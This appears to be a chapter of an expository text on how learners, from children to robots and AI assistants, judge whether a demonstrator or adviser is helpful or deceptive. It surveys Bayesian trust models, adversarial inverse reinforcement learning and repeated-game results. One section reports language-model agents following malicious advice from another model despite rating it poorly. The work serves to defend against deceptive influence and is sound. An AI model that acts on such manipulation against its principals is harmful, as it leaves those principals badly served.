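The child's belief that the speaker is helpful falls from 0.60 to 0.33, and the belief that they are knowledgeable falls from 0.60 to 0.44. If the speaker's knowledge and intent stay the same, their next label has a 14 per cent chance of being right, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess. The child should therefore treat that label as weak evidence that it is wrong.

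Ignorant speakers are right one time in four whether they mean to help or deceive, because a deceiver who doesn't know the right word sometimes says it by accident. The child therefore can't tell whether an ignorant speaker means well.

Knowing a speaker's intent is still more informative than knowing their competence. Suppose there are four possible labels, and a child who knows only the speaker's intent or only their competence gives even odds on the other. A helpful speaker is then right 62.5 per cent of the time and an unhelpful one 12.5 per cent, a ratio of five to one. A knowledgeable speaker is right 50 per cent of the time and an ignorant one 25 per cent, a ratio of two to one.

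### How children come to distrust people

Shafto and colleagues compared their model with four published experiments. In one, a puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a sweet, and pointed to a cup. Four-year-olds always chose the cup it pointed to. After the experimenter warned them that the puppet was a "big liar", about 77 per cent chose the other cup. Because there were only two cups, a child who knew that the puppet always lied could find the sweet by choosing the one it didn't point to. Three-year-olds given the same warning still trusted the puppet.

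In the other experiments, children preferred informants who had named familiar objects correctly. They initially preferred their own teacher to a stranger, but switched to the stranger if the teacher got familiar names wrong and the stranger got them right. When most of a group agreed on a new name, children believed the majority. The model predicts this because several ignorant or unhelpful people are unlikely to choose the same wrong name by chance. This reasoning fails if they agreed on the name beforehand.

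In the model, a child's trust has a starting level and a strength, which works like a number of past encounters. The starting level of trust in people's helpfulness that best fitted four-year-olds was 0.6, with a strength of 1. For three-year-olds it was 0.9, with a strength of 3. If a child is certain that an informant knows the answer, then after *m* misleading acts the child expects help next time with probability

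starting level × strength / (strength + *m*)

For the four-year-old, this falls to 0.30 after one misleading act. For the three-year-old, it is still 0.68 after one and 0.54 after two, and drops below a half only after the third. Real three-year-olds can be even slower. Eaves and Shafto describe an experiment in which an informant pointed to the empty cup on each of ten trials, repeatedly fooling three-year-olds but not four-year-olds.

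Eaves and Shafto later fitted a version of the model to 11 studies with 24 groups or conditions, covering ages from eight months to adulthood. The best-fitting beliefs about helpfulness changed with age, while those about knowledge hardly changed. At 18 months, the model fitted best with a belief that nearly everyone is helpful, which was hard to shift. By five and a half years, the best-fitting belief about helpfulness was more neutral and easier to change.

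This account has some weak points. Three-year-olds may not have understood the word "liar". Eaves and Shafto acknowledge that their result depends partly on including studies designed to show how children's understanding of deception develops. They also left out many studies that the model couldn't represent without extra assumptions, and only one of the studies they included tested adults. Shafto and colleagues add that their deceiver always lies, whereas a real one may sometimes tell the truth to deceive.

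### Turning trust down

Robots can already discount what a person does in a simpler way, by lowering the rationality parameter β. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) treat β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. If the person's movements don't fit the model, the robot lowers β and predicts their next steps less confidently, whether or not the person is irrational.

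The robot was a small drone that had to fly past someone walking across a room. It assigned probabilities to about ten values of β and updated them by Bayes' rule after each movement it observed. It gave older observations less weight so that it could regain confidence.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. In one setting, people walked around a coffee spill that the drone's model didn't include. A drone with β fixed at 10 kept predicting that they would walk straight ahead and came dangerously close. The drone that inferred β nearly always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than drones with a fixed high or low β. When people walked straight to a goal that the drone's model included, inferring β did no harm. However, the drone only had to avoid these people, and none of them was trying to influence it.

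Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied the same idea to learning goals. Their robot arm keeps a joint belief about θ and β:

b′(θ, β) ∝ π(a | s; θ, β) × b(θ, β)

In one example, the arm learns how to carry a cup. It can represent a preference for efficient movement, for keeping the cup near the table, or for keeping it away from a laptop. When a real person demonstrated keeping the cup near the table, the arm identified the goal with fairly high confidence despite the person's unsteady movements. It then received a simulated demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, a preference it couldn't represent. It assigned nearly equal probability to each possible goal, and the highest probability to the lowest values of β.

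If β is zero for every goal, the action is equally likely under all of them, so the arm's belief about θ doesn't change. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could then ask for clarification or ignore the correction. They also point out that a person may want something the robot can't represent, yet behave in a way that one of its existing hypotheses explains fairly well. The robot will then attribute the remaining mismatch to small human errors, when the actual cause is that its hypotheses don't include the person's goal.

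A deceiver who imitates someone with other preferences exploits this weakness. Suppose an assistant watches the neighbour who keeps to the pavement. It starts out treating the grass as equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and β as equally likely to be 0 or 5. A person loses 1 point for walking on forbidden grass. After four walks on the pavement, the assistant gives a probability of 0.89 to the grass being forbidden, and the same probability to β being 5. The assistant becomes more confident in its human model because the neighbour's behaviour fits a false goal so well.

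### Turning trust around

Even when the assistant lowers β, it can at most ignore the person. Fisac, Bobu and their colleagues allow only values of zero or more, and no such value can make taking a tomato in the kitchen example count as evidence for a sandwich. If β were −1, seeing someone take the tomato would lower the probability the assistant assigns to soup from 0.50 to 0.27.

A negative β describes only someone who prefers actions with a low reward. The neighbour finds the grass and the pavement equally convenient, so when the grass is allowed, the model predicts the pavement half the time whatever the value of β. With a negative α, the model predicts the neighbour's behaviour better because the person's choice depends on what the assistant will conclude. The literal assistant's probability that the grass is allowed is 1/3 after a walk on the pavement and 1 after a walk on the grass.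 With α = −1, a person hiding that the grass is allowed chooses the pavement three times in four. With a very large negative α, they choose it every time, as the neighbour does.

A recent system for learning from human comparisons gives each person a trust value that can be negative. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, consider several experts who each compare pairs of recordings of a simulated robot. The probability that expert *i* prefers recording A to recording B is

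1 / (1 + exp(−tᵢ × (R(A) − R(B))))

where R is the reward that the system is learning and tᵢ is its trust in that expert. This is the Boltzmann formula with a separate β for each expert, which may now fall below zero. The system learns R and all the trust values together. An expert who usually agrees with R gains trust, one who answers at random drifts towards zero, and one who consistently disagrees acquires a negative value. The system then reverses that expert's answers and learns from them.

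In four simulated robot tasks with adversarial experts, using a single value for each expert worked better than treating all experts alike, and better than two methods that try to limit the effect of unreliable individual answers. A single value can describe an expert who reverses every answer, but it is a poor description of one who is honest about most comparisons and lies about the few they care about.

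The method also needs most of the experts to be reliable. If every reward and trust value changes sign, the formula gives the same probabilities, so the experts' answers can't show which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues start with a reward of zero and equal trust in everyone, which lets the majority determine the sign. In artificial tests with a reliable majority, the system found the right sign about 99 per cent of the time. If most of the experts were hostile, it would tend to learn the opposite reward and distrust the honest minority.

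### Why behaviour alone can't reveal intent

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this ambiguity is general. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner *p*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(R), and has to infer both *p* and R from it.

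Now define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward what *p* would do with its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R)

Someone who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always chooses the actions that serve it worst. Watching the person in new situations doesn't help tell which is true, because both descriptions predict the same behavior in every situation.

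The usual remedy of preferring the simpler explanation does little to separate the two descriptions, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs and so barely changes its complexity. Some absurd descriptions are simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing and acts as they do for no reason, or that they value each of their actions for its own sake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that any description people would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to specify human biases in detail.

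If an assistant makes no assumptions about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about irrational people, but the same problem arises with deceitful ones. In Eaves and Shafto's model, an unhelpful informant chooses each action with probability proportional to 1 minus the learner's belief in the truth. If the only two possibilities are that the grass is allowed or forbidden, 1 minus the belief that it is allowed equals the belief that it is forbidden. Someone hiding that the grass is allowed therefore acts exactly like someone helpfully showing that it is forbidden. Both always take the pavement, so the learner cannot tell them apart however many walks it observes.

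The appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper gives an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win money and, judging by the odds, expect to win the hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and, judging by his confidence, expect to lose it. The two goals are exact opposites here, but either would lead her to call.

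Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking at how Alice reaches her decision might settle the question, if one could tell what each step of her thinking meant. In practice, people would watch her in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's hand, but this assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that an assistant needs some too. Examples include the assumption that most experts are reliable and a child's initial belief that people usually help.

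### When the grass proves to be allowed

An assistant can also learn about the demonstrator's intent by finding out the truth some other way. Children in the experiments could judge a speaker because they already knew what a ball was.

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the neighbour is hostile and always takes the pavement, whether or not walking on the grass is allowed. Otherwise the neighbour is careless, and takes the pavement half the time if walking on the grass is allowed and always if it isn't. The assistant starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that it is allowed. The table shows the assistant's beliefs after it has only seen the neighbour take the pavement.

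| Walks on the pavement | Belief that the grass is allowed | Suspicion before learning the truth | Suspicion on learning that the grass is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 13% | 18% |
| 2 | 24.5% | 15% | 31% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 16% | 47% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 17% | 64% |

While the assistant doesn't know whether the grass is allowed, the probability it assigns to the neighbour being hostile starts at 10 per cent and never exceeds 18.2 per cent, however many times it sees the neighbour take the pavement. The neighbour could be doing so because the grass is forbidden. If the owner then says that the grass is allowed, each walk on the pavement doubles the odds that the neighbour is hostile, from 1 to 9 at the start to 16 to 9 after four walks. The probability passes a half only at the fourth walk, because a careless person would also take the pavement three times in a row one time in eight. If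 the owner says instead that the grass is forbidden, the probability returns to 10 per cent, since anyone would have kept to the pavement.

Before the truth comes out, a little suspicion limits how far the assistant's belief that the grass is allowed can fall. For the literal assistant with no suspicion, this belief falls towards zero, but for this one it never goes below 1/11. That isn't enough to keep the assistant taking the owner's shortcut. In the earlier example, crossing was worthwhile only if the belief was above 25 per cent, and it falls just below that after the second walk, when the unsuspicious assistant also stops. The assistant would keep crossing indefinitely only if it began with a suspicion of at least one third.

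Evidence about the truth also has to come from someone other than the neighbour. If the neighbour can imitate the owner's voice, the assistant faces the same problem with the new evidence.

### Whether people can recognize a misleading informant

People do badly at this task unless someone warns them. In *Inferring the truth from deception*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2023) ran two online experiments, with 798 and 804 participants, using a version of the rectangle game. Participants saw four clues, all of them true, about each of eight hidden rectangles and guessed the rectangle after every clue.

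The researchers varied how the clues were chosen. A helpful informant wanted the guesses to be accurate, and a random one had no influence over the clues. Two other informants wanted the guesses to be wrong. The misleading one thought the participant trusted her, so she gave clues that suggested a false rectangle. The uninformative one knew the participant was suspicious, so she gave clues that revealed little. Half the conditions included a story explaining the informant's intent. In the second experiment, participants also saw the true rectangle after every other round.

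At the end, participants said how they thought the informant had chosen the clues. The table shows the percentage who were right. For the two unhelpful informants, Alister and colleagues accepted either "misleading" or "uninformative" as correct.

| Informant | Told, first experiment | Told, second experiment | Not told, first experiment | Not told, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 83% | 81% | 5% | 3% |
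| Uninformative | 89% | 82% | 47% | 47% |
| Random | 64% | 51% | 30% | 30% |
| Helpful | 82% | 94% | 46% | 76% |

The high figures for people who knew the story partly measure memory, since participants had to pass a quiz about it before they began. The figures of 5 and 3 per cent for people who met the misleading informant without a warning are more informative. Random guessing would have produced 50 per cent, because two of the four answers counted as correct, so nearly all of these people decided that she was helpful or that the clues were random. Seeing the true rectangle four times in the second experiment didn't change this.

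Knowing the informant's intent didn't help people much with the rectangles either. In the first experiment, participants drew fairly tight rectangles around the clues whether or not the informant was helpful. That works with a helpful informant, but clues from a misleading one should make a larger rectangle more likely. After feedback in the second experiment, people with unhelpful informants drew wider rectangles, but only about as wide as if the clues were random.

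The feedback therefore moved people from a positive α to roughly zero. They became less trusting but didn't learn the deceiver's strategy, which would have required a negative α. Many participants without a helpful informant said they didn't know how to interpret the clues and had guessed.

The gap between people and the model may be smaller than it looks. The model treats all rectangles as equally likely at the start, but participants may have expected small or medium ones. The game is also abstract, and people may detect deception more easily in familiar situations.

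In a follow-up study, *Practicing deception does not make you better at handling it*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2024) gave participants a chance to play the deceptive informant, but the participants still struggled to learn the unhelpful informants' strategy. Ransom's pirates could choose misleading hints when they knew that an explorer was trusting, so the difficulty seems to lie in reasoning backwards from the hint to the truth.

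### Language models and bad advice

Some language models follow bad advice even when they can tell that it is bad. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models as agents, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best offer in an online marketplace without falling for a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another language model advised them. It knew the right answer and was told either to help or to mislead.

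Without advice, the models succeeded on 67 to 74 per cent of tasks on average. Helpful advice raised the overall average to 91 per cent, and malicious advice lowered success by about 41 percentage points. Models that did well alone were not significantly better at resisting bad advice. There were only 24 tasks, four of them on websites, so the figures for individual models are rough.

The researchers then asked the agents to rate each suggestion from −1 (directly against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). On average, every model rated malicious suggestions below zero and helpful ones above it. The agents could often recognize bad advice but didn't use that judgement enough when deciding what to do.

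Robinson and colleagues therefore added a program that uses these ratings to keep a running Bayesian estimate of how useful the adviser is. The program compares this with an estimate of how well the agent would do alone to determine whether the agent should follow the advice. With this program, malicious advice no longer made the agents do worse than they did alone, and they kept most of the benefit of good advice.

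These agents already knew their goal, so they could judge a suggestion without trusting the adviser. An assistant that is still learning θ can't judge a walk on the pavement this way, because whether the walk is a good lesson depends on the rule the assistant is trying to learn.

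## Guarding against a hostile demonstrator without losing honest ones

An assistant that can't tell whether a demonstrator is helping could treat everyone as an opponent. Game theory offers methods for acting well on that assumption, even when the opponent's goal is unknown. But the assistant would also lose what honest people could teach it, so a designer has to weigh the protection against the lost help.

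### Treating the other player as an enemy

In *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) changed the assistance game so that whatever one player gains, the other loses. The other ingredients are the same, including a reward parameter θ that only one player sees. They call the player who sees θ the attacker and the other the defender, because their main example is computer security. An intruder in a company's network may want to steal customers' payment details or shut down machinery, and the defender doesn't know which. Both players move at the same time, then see each other's moves and the new state of the network.

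The defender can't simply apply Bayes' rule, because it has no reliable model of how the human will behave. An attacker chooses how to behave and has an incentive to depart from whatever the defender expects.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a second game, the dual game, in which the attacker chooses θ as well as the moves. The defender keeps one number for each possible θ, in place of a list of probabilities, and updates these numbers using only the attacker's moves and the state of the network. It then picks moves that limit what an attacker could achieve under any θ. An earlier theorem shows that a best strategy for the defender in the dual game is also a best strategy in the original game.

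A small example shows how such a list can replace a belief. Suppose an intruder wants a file that is equally likely to be on server A or server B. Each day the intruder attacks one server and the defender guards one. The intruder gains 1 by attacking the right server while it is unguarded, and 0 otherwise. The defender tracks the average amount per day that an intruder who wanted A would have gained so far, and the same average for one who wanted B. If only one average is above 1/4, the defender guards the corresponding server. If both are, it chooses a server at random, with odds in proportion to how far each average is above 1/4. In the long run this keeps both averages to about 1/4 or less, and the defender never has to estimate how the intruder behaves.

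The example also shows that deceit reduces the intruder's gain. On a single day, an intruder who attacks the right server succeeds half the time against a defender who guards at random. If the intruder does this every day, the defender soon guards that server permanently. To keep the defender unsure which server to guard, the intruder has to attack the wrong one half the time, which lowers the average gain to 1/4.

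Zhang and colleagues tested their method on simulated attack graphs, which map the ways into a computer system. Each graph had 6 to 10 nodes, representing conditions such as control of a particular machine, and each link was an exploit with some chance of success. The attacker chose which exploits to try while the defender chose which to block, and each move carried a penalty for the player who made it. They compared their method with defences from multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from examples of past play and then treats those goals as fixed.

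Attackers earned less against the new defences. Zhang and colleagues believe this is because an attacker can deceive the defender only for so long before having to pursue its real goal, which reveals that goal to the defender. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of distrust, because the older defences lacked both distrust and the ability to learn during the attack. The graphs were also small, with at most 64 states.

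The explanation fits an intruder who has to reach a particular server, but not the neighbour, who gets what they want whenever the assistant stays off the grass. The deceit alone achieves the neighbour's goal, so they never have to reveal that goal. The poacher who pretends to be another type eventually reveals the truth, but too late to help a ranger who has already committed to a patrol.

An assistant also can't use this method with its own principal. The defender learns θ in order to frustrate it, so if the principal wanted soup, the assistant would try to keep soup away from them.

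### Planning for deceit on the road

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for a robot to keep learning about a person while allowing for deceit. In the paper's main example, a self-driving car approaches someone crossing the road and doesn't know whether they are on foot or on a Segway, which can move up to four times as fast. The car plans for how its beliefs will change, and for the possibility that the person will move misleadingly now to exploit those beliefs later.

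Planning for every possible movement would often leave the car stuck, so the car assumes the person will never do something that only a very unlikely type of person could do. It sets aside any type whose probability falls below a threshold, but brings that type back if new evidence raises its probability. The pedagogic assistant that expects a perfect teacher can't bring back a goal it has rejected.

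The researchers ran 1,000 simulated crossings with each kind of person. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car crashed or left the road, then the percentage in which it didn't finish within ten seconds. The second percentage includes the runs counted in the first.

| Simulated person | Car acts on the likeliest type | Car always guards against every type | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|
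| Ordinary, slightly erratic | 10.3 / 10.3 | 5.2 / 54.5 | 0.5 / 0.7 |
| Deceptive, within the car's assumption | 40.7 / 40.7 | 22.3 / 84.6 | 5.7 / 5.9 |
| Deceptive, free to break the assumption | 62.5 / 62.5 | 8.1 / 84.4 | 36.4 / 36.4 |

The constantly cautious car left more than half its runs unfinished even when the other person was ordinary and not hostile. The car in Deception Game avoided nearly all of that problem, but when the deceiver acted in ways its model ruled out, it failed over four times as often as the cautious car.

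In theory, the method guarantees safety as long as its assumption holds, but these simulations used an approximate solution, so the guarantee did not apply. In a simpler version that Hu and colleagues could solve almost exactly, the car had no failures in 1,000 runs when the assumption held, and failed in 3.3 per cent of runs when the person violated the assumption.

The car can also act to expose a deceiver. In one run, the person hid whether they were on foot or riding a Segway by alternating between movements typical of each. When the car turned left, the person moved to block it, which revealed that they were on foot. The car then turned right and passed safely in front of them.

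The car always knows its own goal, which is to get past without hitting anyone, so it needs to predict the person but not to learn from them what to do. An assistant that is equally wary of a demonstrator also gives up some of what the demonstrator could teach it.

### The price of suspicion

The grass example shows how much it gives up. Suppose a share *e* of the people the assistant watches are hostile and always take the pavement. The rest are perfect teachers, who walk on the grass if that is allowed and on the pavement if it isn't. The assistant knows *e* but not who is hostile, and it starts by assuming a 50% chance that walking on the grass is allowed.

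If the grass is allowed, only hostile people take the pavement. If it is forbidden, everyone does. After seeing someone take the pavement, the assistant's belief that the grass is allowed is therefore

e / (1 + e)

As before, the owner gains 3 when the assistant crosses allowed grass and loses 1 when it crosses forbidden grass, so crossing is worthwhile if this belief is above 1/4. That happens only when *e* is above 1/3. Below that level, a hostile neighbour can always keep the assistant off the grass. When *e* is above 1/3, the neighbour has no influence because the assistant crosses whichever route it sees someone take. But it then also ignores an honest person who takes the pavement to warn it that the grass is forbidden, and the owner loses 1 each time.

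The table shows the owner's average gain per trip if half of all lawns are allowed.

| Share of hostile people | Assistant heeds a pavement walk | Assistant always crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

An assistant that misjudges *e* can be too suspicious or too trusting. The owner loses an average of 0.5 per trip if the assistant is suspicious when everyone is honest, and 1 if it is trusting when everyone is hostile.

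At even odds, the threshold of one third is the owner's loss from crossing forbidden grass divided by the gain from crossing allowed grass. If the loss were more than 3, the assistant should stay off the grass after a pavement walk even if every demonstrator were hostile. If the loss were only 0.03, a suspicion of just over 1 per cent would be enough to make the assistant ignore honest warnings.

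Watching a second person helps, though watching the same person again doesn't. If *e* is 0.4, the assistant's belief is 0.29 after one person takes the pavement, so it crosses. After a second person does the same, its belief falls to 0.14 and it stays off. Two honest people can therefore persuade the assistant to stay off when one can't, but so can two hostile neighbours who coordinate.

### Whether repetition solves the problem

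An assistant that meets the same person many times could try different responses and keep the one that works best. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no way of doing this works with every partner, even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy.

Loftin and Oliehoek model an assistant and a partner who play the same game forever. The assistant knows the payoffs but not how the partner behaves. They measure the assistant's regret, which is how much higher its long-run average payoff would have been if it had followed the best fixed strategy from the start. This comparison accounts for how the partner might have behaved differently in that case.

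An unforgiving partner makes some regret unavoidable. Suppose one partner cooperates only as long as the assistant chooses action 1, and another only as long as it chooses action 2. After one wrong choice, either partner switches permanently to a safe option. Cooperation yields a reward of 2 per round, and the safe option yields 1. The assistant must make its first choice without knowing which partner it has. It can do no better than pick an action by tossing a coin and stick to it, which yields an average reward of 1.5 per round.

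Loftin and Oliehoek therefore excluded such partners. They required that if the assistant commits to any one action, it eventually earns the same average payoff whatever happened earlier. The impossibility remains. In the game they use to prove it, both players choose one of N actions and earn 1 if their choices match. The proof covers three kinds of assistant:

- **An assistant that eventually settles on one action.** The partner chooses at random until the assistant has almost certainly settled. After that, the partner matches only the action on which the assistant was least likely to settle. The assistant usually ends up with a payoff of 1/N per round, when it could have had 1.
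- **An assistant that never stops exploring.** The partner works out how long the assistant will probably stay with its current action, chooses at random until then, and would match it from then on. The assistant nearly always moves on too soon to find this out.
- **An assistant that may do either.** The partner uses whichever of these strategies does more damage.

The resulting regret per round is at least about ½ × ((N − 2)/N)², where N is the number of actions. This bound is 0.32 for ten actions and approaches 0.5 as N grows.

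To do this, the partner has to know exactly how the assistant learns. For the third kind of assistant, the strategy may also be impossible for any computer to carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable assistant could succeed with every computable partner that forgives mistakes. The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't imply that ordinary people behave this way, but it does mean that a designer has to assume something about the partner before promising that the assistant will learn to cooperate.

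One workable assumption is that the assistant can test any action for some fixed period and get a good estimate of its long-run payoff, whatever happened before. A partner who reacts only to the last few rounds can satisfy this, but partners who learn in many other natural ways don't. For example, a partner might respond to how often the assistant has taken each action since the beginning. After taking one action for 1,000 rounds, the assistant may have to take another for more than 1,000 rounds before the partner responds.

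Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt only when it makes sense given what they believe. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023) constructs classes of learners that reliably cooperate with one another, but leaves open whether a single assistant could cooperate with every partner of this kind. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026), Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues also found that average regret may never shrink in the worst case. It can shrink only if there are limits on how strongly the players' behaviour depends on the past and on how much the comparison strategy changes over time.

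Repetition also gives a deceiver time to build false expectations and then exploit them. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a pool player who loses on purpose, persuades an opponent to play for money and then wins. The paper studies learners that respond to how often the other player has taken each action.

In one game, which can be played with coins, the deceiver shows heads or tails and the learner tries to show the same side. The learner takes 1 point from the deceiver if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. It can also sit out for a tiny reward. The learner predicts the next side from how often it has seen each one. Against this learner, a player in the deceiver's role who announces 50-50 odds and sticks to them averages 0, but a deceiver who alternates tails and heads wins every second round. After the first tails,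 the learner expects another, and the deceiver shows heads. The counts are then equal, so the learner sits out while the deceiver shows tails, and the cycle repeats.

In other games deception gains nothing, for instance when one action is best for the learner whatever the other player does. An assistant in that position is safe because it doesn't need to learn from anyone. Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that even a nearly optimal deception can be too hard to compute, but a deceiver may not need one, since alternating between heads and tails requires no computation.

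### Limiting the loss

An assistant that can't be sure of cooperating could at least limit how badly it does. Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that a learner should do nearly as well as possible with a chosen class of partners and never earn much less than its maximin value (also called its security value) with anyone. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, explain that a learner has to guess what kind of partner it will meet, but should protect itself in case the guess is wrong. They also require a learner to cooperate well with copies of itself.

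The original method was designed for partners who don't adapt. In *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, Powers and Shoham extended it to partners who react to the most recent rounds. The learner experiments first, then adopts the strategy that looks best, and plays safe whenever its average payoff falls below the security value. In simulations of 200,000 rounds against a range of other learning methods, the method did best in nearly every type of game, though not in the most adversarial ones. The experimenting can take a long time. If a partner reacts to the learner's last ten choices between two actions, there are 1,024 histories to try.

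The same idea can help with the grass if the assistant visits a new lawn every day and sees what it earns. It would average 1 point per trip if it ignored everyone and always crossed, so it can listen to demonstrators as long as it averages at least 1 and ignore them if the average falls lower. It earns 1.5 points per trip with honest teachers, so it continues to trust them, but 0 with a neighbour who always lies, so it soon stops listening. The assistant doesn't need to know *e* in advance.

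A more careful neighbour can stay just within the limit by lying about one third of the allowed lawns and being honest about the rest, which keeps the assistant's average at exactly 1. The owner is then no worse off than if the assistant had ignored everyone, but loses a third of what an honest demonstrator would have provided.

This protection disappears if there is only one lawn. The assistant earns 0 every day by staying off, which is also the most it can guarantee on a lawn that may be forbidden. Its average never falls below this safe level, so it has no reason to stop trusting the neighbour. The owner misses out on 3 points a day, but the assistant doesn't see a missed gain as a loss.

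### Learning together

Much stronger guarantees are possible when the person cooperates with the assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study an assistance game in which the person has a new preference in each round and the assistant sees the reward that follows. As the number of rounds grows, their method raises the pair's average reward to at least about 63 per cent of what the best joint plan would earn, which matches their upper limit for efficient algorithms.

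The person has to work out what a planner controlling both players would do, carry out the human half of that plan, and rarely change it. The assistant has to keep a separate record of results for each human action and adjust quickly when the plan changes. Loftin and Oliehoek's partner is instead chosen to defeat the assistant, and it changes its behaviour so that the assistant never learns what would work. The two results don't conflict, because the first assumes a partner chosen to suit the assistant.

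The assistant's half of the method could still be useful with a dishonest person, since it relies on results and assumes nothing about motives. On a series of new lawns, the assistant would record its results separately for days when the person took the pavement and days when they took the grass. If a hostile neighbour always took the pavement, crossing the grass on those days would earn 1 point on average, and the assistant would learn to cross. With an honest teacher, crossing on pavement days would lose 1 point, and the assistant would learn to stay off. To learn this, it would have to ignore some honest warnings, and the owner would lose 1 point each time.

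The guarantee for the pair also requires that nobody chooses the person's preferences in response to earlier rounds. Suppose there are three possible preferences but the person has only two signals to convey them. Whatever preferences come up, some fixed code would have been right at least two thirds of the time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that an adversary who picks each preference after studying past rounds can hold the pair's expected success rate to one half, however the pair learns. A hostile manager might be able to do this by deciding which tasks an honest worker brings to the assistant.

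### What partial remedies cost honest people

A designer can discourage deceit by requiring **costly signals**. Suppose the assistant treats a walk along the pavement as a warning to keep off the grass only if the person pays a fee for each trip across the grass that the warning prevents. An honest owner would pay up to 1 point per trip to keep the assistant off forbidden grass. A fee of 0.75 deters a neighbour who values an empty lawn at 0.5 per trip, but it also takes three quarters of the owner's benefit from giving the warning. A neighbour who values an empty lawn at 2 per trip would pay more than any honest owner, so no fee can exclude this neighbour without excluding honest owners too. A fee would also silence a guest who gains nothing from giving an honest warning. As with costly demonstrations when an assistant has several principals, the remedy works only if lying costs more than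 the liar gains.

Returning the fee when a warning proves correct would be fairer to honest people, but the assistant then needs some way to find out the truth. If it has one, it can also use **checks against known outcomes**. Suppose that for one lawn in ten, the assistant secretly knows walking on the grass is allowed, and it watches what people do there. A perfect teacher always steps on the grass and passes, but one demonstration in ten teaches the assistant nothing new. Honest people who aren't trying to teach fare worse, because they take the pavement half the time for no particular reason. If one failure lost them the assistant's trust, half of them would lose it at their first check.

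Such checks are good at catching people who lie often. If a tenth of the allowed lawns are checks and the neighbour can't tell which, a neighbour who lies about seven allowed lawns escapes detection 48 per cent of the time. One who lies about only one escapes 90 per cent of the time, and can choose the lawn that matters most to them. A neighbour who recognizes the checks can pass them all.

A designer can also require **more evidence before irreversible acts**. Suppose the lawn may be newly seeded, so that crossing it at the wrong time ruins it and the owner loses 100 points. The assistant should then cross only if it puts the probability that the grass is allowed above 100/103, or about 0.97. Suppose also that one person in ten is a trespasser who steps on the grass whether or not it is allowed, and everyone else is a perfect teacher. If the assistant starts from even odds, seeing one person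 step on the grass raises its probability to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so it waits. Seeing a second person independently do the same raises it to about 0.99, so it crosses.

Under this rule, an honest owner loses 3 points on each trip until someone else confirms that the grass is allowed, which may take a long time if the owner lives alone. The rule also doesn't stop the neighbour, who wants the assistant to stay off the grass. Staying off for one day is easy to reverse, so the assistant needs little evidence to do it, and it can make the same choice every day.
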